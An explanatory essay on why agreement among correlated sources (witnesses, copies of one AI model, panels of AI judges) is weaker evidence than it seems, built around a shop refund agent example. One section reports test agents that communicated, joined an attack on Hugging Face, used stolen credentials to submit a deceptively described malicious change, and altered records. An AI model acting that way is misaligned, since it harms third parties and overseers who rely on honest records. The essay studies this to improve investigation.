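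Agreement between two accounts supports a claim only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose two clerks each misremember a detail one time in five. Both will be wrong about it one time in 25 if their mistakes are unconnected, but one time in five if whatever misleads one always misleads the other. In that case, the second clerk's agreement adds no support for the claim.

### How many separate sources a set of accounts is worth

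Most sources fall between these extremes. The correlation between two sources' errors is 0 if a mistake by one is no guide to whether the other is also mistaken, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. If r is the average correlation across all pairs of n sources, then:

effective number of independent sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 20 accounts with r = 0.5, this gives 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. The investigator's 20 interviews therefore give her slightly less evidence than interviews with two unconnected people would.

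The formula comes from the mathematics of averaging. Variance measures how widely errors scatter, and averaging n unconnected measurements divides the variance of the error by n. When the errors are correlated, they cancel less, and the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the number of unconnected sources that would give an equally precise average.

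The effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r. When r is 0.5, the limit is 2, so interviewing 100 people instead of 20 would raise the effective number only from 1.90 to 1.98. The investigator would gain more from adding one source with different weaknesses, such as the courier's log.

Calculating r requires many questions with known answers. The kettle refund is a single case, and the investigator doesn't yet know its cause. In most investigations, therefore, nobody can calculate r, and the formula is mainly useful as a reminder not to judge the strength of the evidence by the number of accounts that agree.

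### Witnesses who talk to each other

Psychologists have studied how witnesses come to share errors. *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, by Wright, Memon and colleagues, describes the three employees who were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used in the Oklahoma City bombing. Two at first thought he had been alone. The third, who was more confident, remembered an accomplice, and after the three talked, the other two also came to believe there had been one. The FBI now thinks the supposed accomplice was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day. An investigator who arrived after that conversation would have heard three matching statements, all based on one person's mistake.

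In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) reproduced the effect in an experiment. The two people in each pair watched different videos of the same event, each with details the other lacked. Some pairs discussed the event before each person took a memory test alone. Of the witnesses who had discussed the event, 71 percent recalled at least one detail they could only have learned from the discussion.

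According to Wright and colleagues, a witness may adopt another's error to avoid an awkward disagreement, because she decides the other person had a better view, or because she forms a false memory of something she only heard about. Answering in private removes only the awkwardness, and researchers who compared private answers with public ones found large effects in both.

Witnesses can also influence each other without meeting. *Blame Conformity*, a study of how misinformation shifts blame, notes that a police officer may tell one witness what another has said. An investigator who asks the clerk "your colleague thinks it was the threat, do you agree?" makes the clerk's account less independent of the colleague's. Wright and colleagues recommend asking witnesses whether they have talked to one another, and not treating their memories as independent evidence if they have.

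Discussion can also remove errors. In *Recounting a Common Experience*, Vredeveldt and van Koppen (2018) showed a short film to 75 pairs of strangers and interviewed everyone alone. They then interviewed some pairs together and the rest alone again. Across both interviews, the pairs who had talked made about 12 errors between them, compared with nearly 15 for the others, and the number of correct details did not differ significantly. The advantage was modest and no longer significant after a third interview. Both members of a pair had also seen the same film, whereas Gabbert and colleagues had made sure that each witness had something false to pass on.

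Vredeveldt and van Koppen conclude that investigators should interview witnesses separately first and then together. This order would also suit Safety-II interviews, for which the FRAM guide recommends talking to two people at once. The separate interviews show what each clerk would say without hearing the other, and the joint one lets them correct each other.

Colleagues can share errors even if they never discuss the case. Members of a crew or shift have the same training, manager and ideas about what counts as good work, so they take the same things for granted. Two clerks who have learned that fairness is the respectable reason for a refund may both give it sincerely and both be wrong, much as the participants and observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment made the same mistakes. If the shop's clerks all explain refunds the same way, the investigator could also talk to a temporary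 worker or someone who has just joined from another shop.

### Asking one model twenty times

Suppose the investigator loads the transcript of the kettle refund into twenty copies of the agent's model and asks each one why it paid. Nineteen answer that the parcel came late. Their agreement is weaker support than nineteen independent accounts would be, because all the copies have the same training and have read the same transcript. If training has made the model favour respectable reasons, every copy will favour them.

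The twenty answers show that the model gives this explanation about 95 percent of the time when asked this question about this transcript, but not that the explanation is true. Similarly, weighing yourself twenty times on the same scales doesn't show that the scales are accurate.

Repetition helps with errors that differ from one attempt to the next. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a common technique for mathematics problems, in which researchers sample one model many times and take the most frequent answer. If the model usually calculates correctly, the correct answers outnumber its occasional errors. But if it makes the same mistake nearly every time, the most frequent answer will be wrong.

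Even retraining a model adds little independent evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two judges from the same small model, changing only the random seed, which determines the random parts of training. Adding the second judge raised the panel's effective number of sources by only 0.11.

### Different models, similar mistakes

An investigator might instead consult models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to test how much such models differ. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice would have given 33 percent. On a second, larger set of models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13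 percent for random choice.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore give an investigator less variety than she expects.

Later studies used the formula to count how many independent sources a panel of AI judges was worth.

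| Study and panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: several models with varied prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

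The nine models in the third row come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than its best member's 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that a panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

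Even unanimous agreement among the models was weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would have been. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Rewording the question or raising the temperature left the effective number of independent judges almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason first lowered it to 1.9. Human panels scored about twice as high as the models, but the comparison probably favours people because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people had given.

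The effective number doesn't measure accuracy. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested shared many errors, but on the same questions their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time. A mixed panel of eleven leading and small models had an effective number of 3.8 and was right 91.5 percent of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of data labelling for online retail, found that a panel of 21 correlated judges outperformed each of its members. Agreement among good judges is still informative, though less so than agreement among the same number of independent judges would be.

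A majority can also outvote the source that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was correct on only 84.3 percent. The best single model scored 90.5 percent. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, often because one wrong option was attractive. So if one model mentions the customer's threat and fourteen others mention only the late parcel, the threat may be worth checking.

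All of these figures concern questions with an answer key, so they don't measure how often models share errors when they explain why an agent acted. There are reasons to expect a high correlation there too. Mayne and colleagues found that an explanation from another family of models provided most of the benefit of a model's own, which suggests that models give much the same reasons. A second model that reads the kettle transcript was not involved in the refund, so its agreement with the agent shows only that the explanation fits what both have read.

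### AI systems as readers of other agents' transcripts

Investigators increasingly need such readers, because agents produce more text than people can read. But when Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Similarly, an AI reader that finds the late delivery a convincing reason may overlook the threat for the same reason the agent did.

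Researchers faced these difficulties on a large scale after an incident in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods.

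The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked samples by hand, but the passages were hard to interpret without their context, so they had to defer substantially to the AI readers.

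The readers made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain, and thinks a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them. But no team of people could have read the material in the time available.

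The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had a second AI reader from the same model review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change. METR considered even the first summary misleading, so the second review had made the shared error harder to see.

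GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on it. The researchers saw no sign that their AI readers were lying, but could not rule it out. Nearly all the other agents ran on an internal OpenAI model. The researchers could not interview that model or rerun its tasks, so they had to infer its reasons from what it had written at the time. Agents had also altered some of the records.

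METR's strongest checks compared one record with another. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one, to find out whether they had the transcripts of all the relevant agents. They concluded that the agents in their collection had sent well over 95 percent of the messages. OpenAI had collected the messages and the transcripts separately, so a missing transcript would probably have left a message with no sender in the collection. Asking an AI reader whether the collection looked complete would not have been an equivalent test.

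The shop could take similar precautions if it had a model read a year of refund transcripts. The investigator could read a random sample herself before seeing the model's summaries, and ask it to quote the passage behind each claim. She could also include some refunds whose causes she had already established by rerunning them. If the model attributes those to late delivery when the threat was responsible, she knows to distrust that explanation in the other transcripts.

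### When accounts disagree

Disagreement between accounts may be what a Safety-II researcher is looking for, whereas a detective usually treats it as an error to resolve. For example, one clerk may say that she counts the 30 days from the order date and asks the manager about late parcels, while another says that he counts from delivery and asks nobody. Both can be right, because they are describing different refunds. Their disagreement shows that the work varies, and the researcher can then ask why each clerk works that way. But if they disagree about a single event, such as who approved the kettle refund, at least one of them is wrong.

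The same distinction applies to an AI agent. Suppose fourteen of twenty copies attribute the kettle refund to the late parcel and six attribute it to the threat. There was only one refund and all the copies read the same transcript, so the disagreement comes from random sampling of their answers, not from variation in the work. It still gives the investigator two explanations to test, and is a sign that the model has no settled answer.

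If the investigator reruns the whole case 20 times and collects one account from each run, differences between the accounts may reflect real differences in the work. Suppose the agent opens the order record in 12 of the runs. If 11 of those 12 accounts mention the delivery date, and only one of the other eight does, the accounts differ because the work did. If seven of the 12 and five of the eight mention it, the accounts vary without following the work. Either way, 12 of the 20 accounts mention the date, so the investigator needs the transcripts to tell the two patterns apart.

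Differences in the chain of thought are a separate case, because a thought that appears in only some runs may change what the agent does in those runs. If runs end in a refund more often when the chain of thought mentions the customer's anger, that variation may be part of how the agent works.

Comparing two agents, such as one for kitchen goods and one for furniture, is closer to comparing two clerks. The investigator should ask each agent the same question many times. If the first mentions lateness in 17 of 20 answers and the second in 6 of 20, their training or instructions probably differ in a way that matters. If the counts are 11 and 9, she has no evidence of a difference, although a single answer from each could easily have suggested one.

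Kohli's study offers some evidence that disagreement between models can come partly from the questions themselves. The nine models tended to disagree more on questions that had also divided the 100 people, though the correlation was weak (0.30). The models ran at temperature zero, so little of their disagreement came from random sampling. The panel's majority matched the answer most people gave 91 percent of the time when the models were unanimous and 63 percent when they were not.

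A manager could use this to find where the refund policy leaves room for judgement. He could have several models decide a few hundred past cases, pick out the ones they disagree on, and put these to his clerks one at a time. If the clerks disagree too, the policy is probably unclear. If they all give the same answer, they may share an unwritten rule that isn't reflected in the models' decisions.
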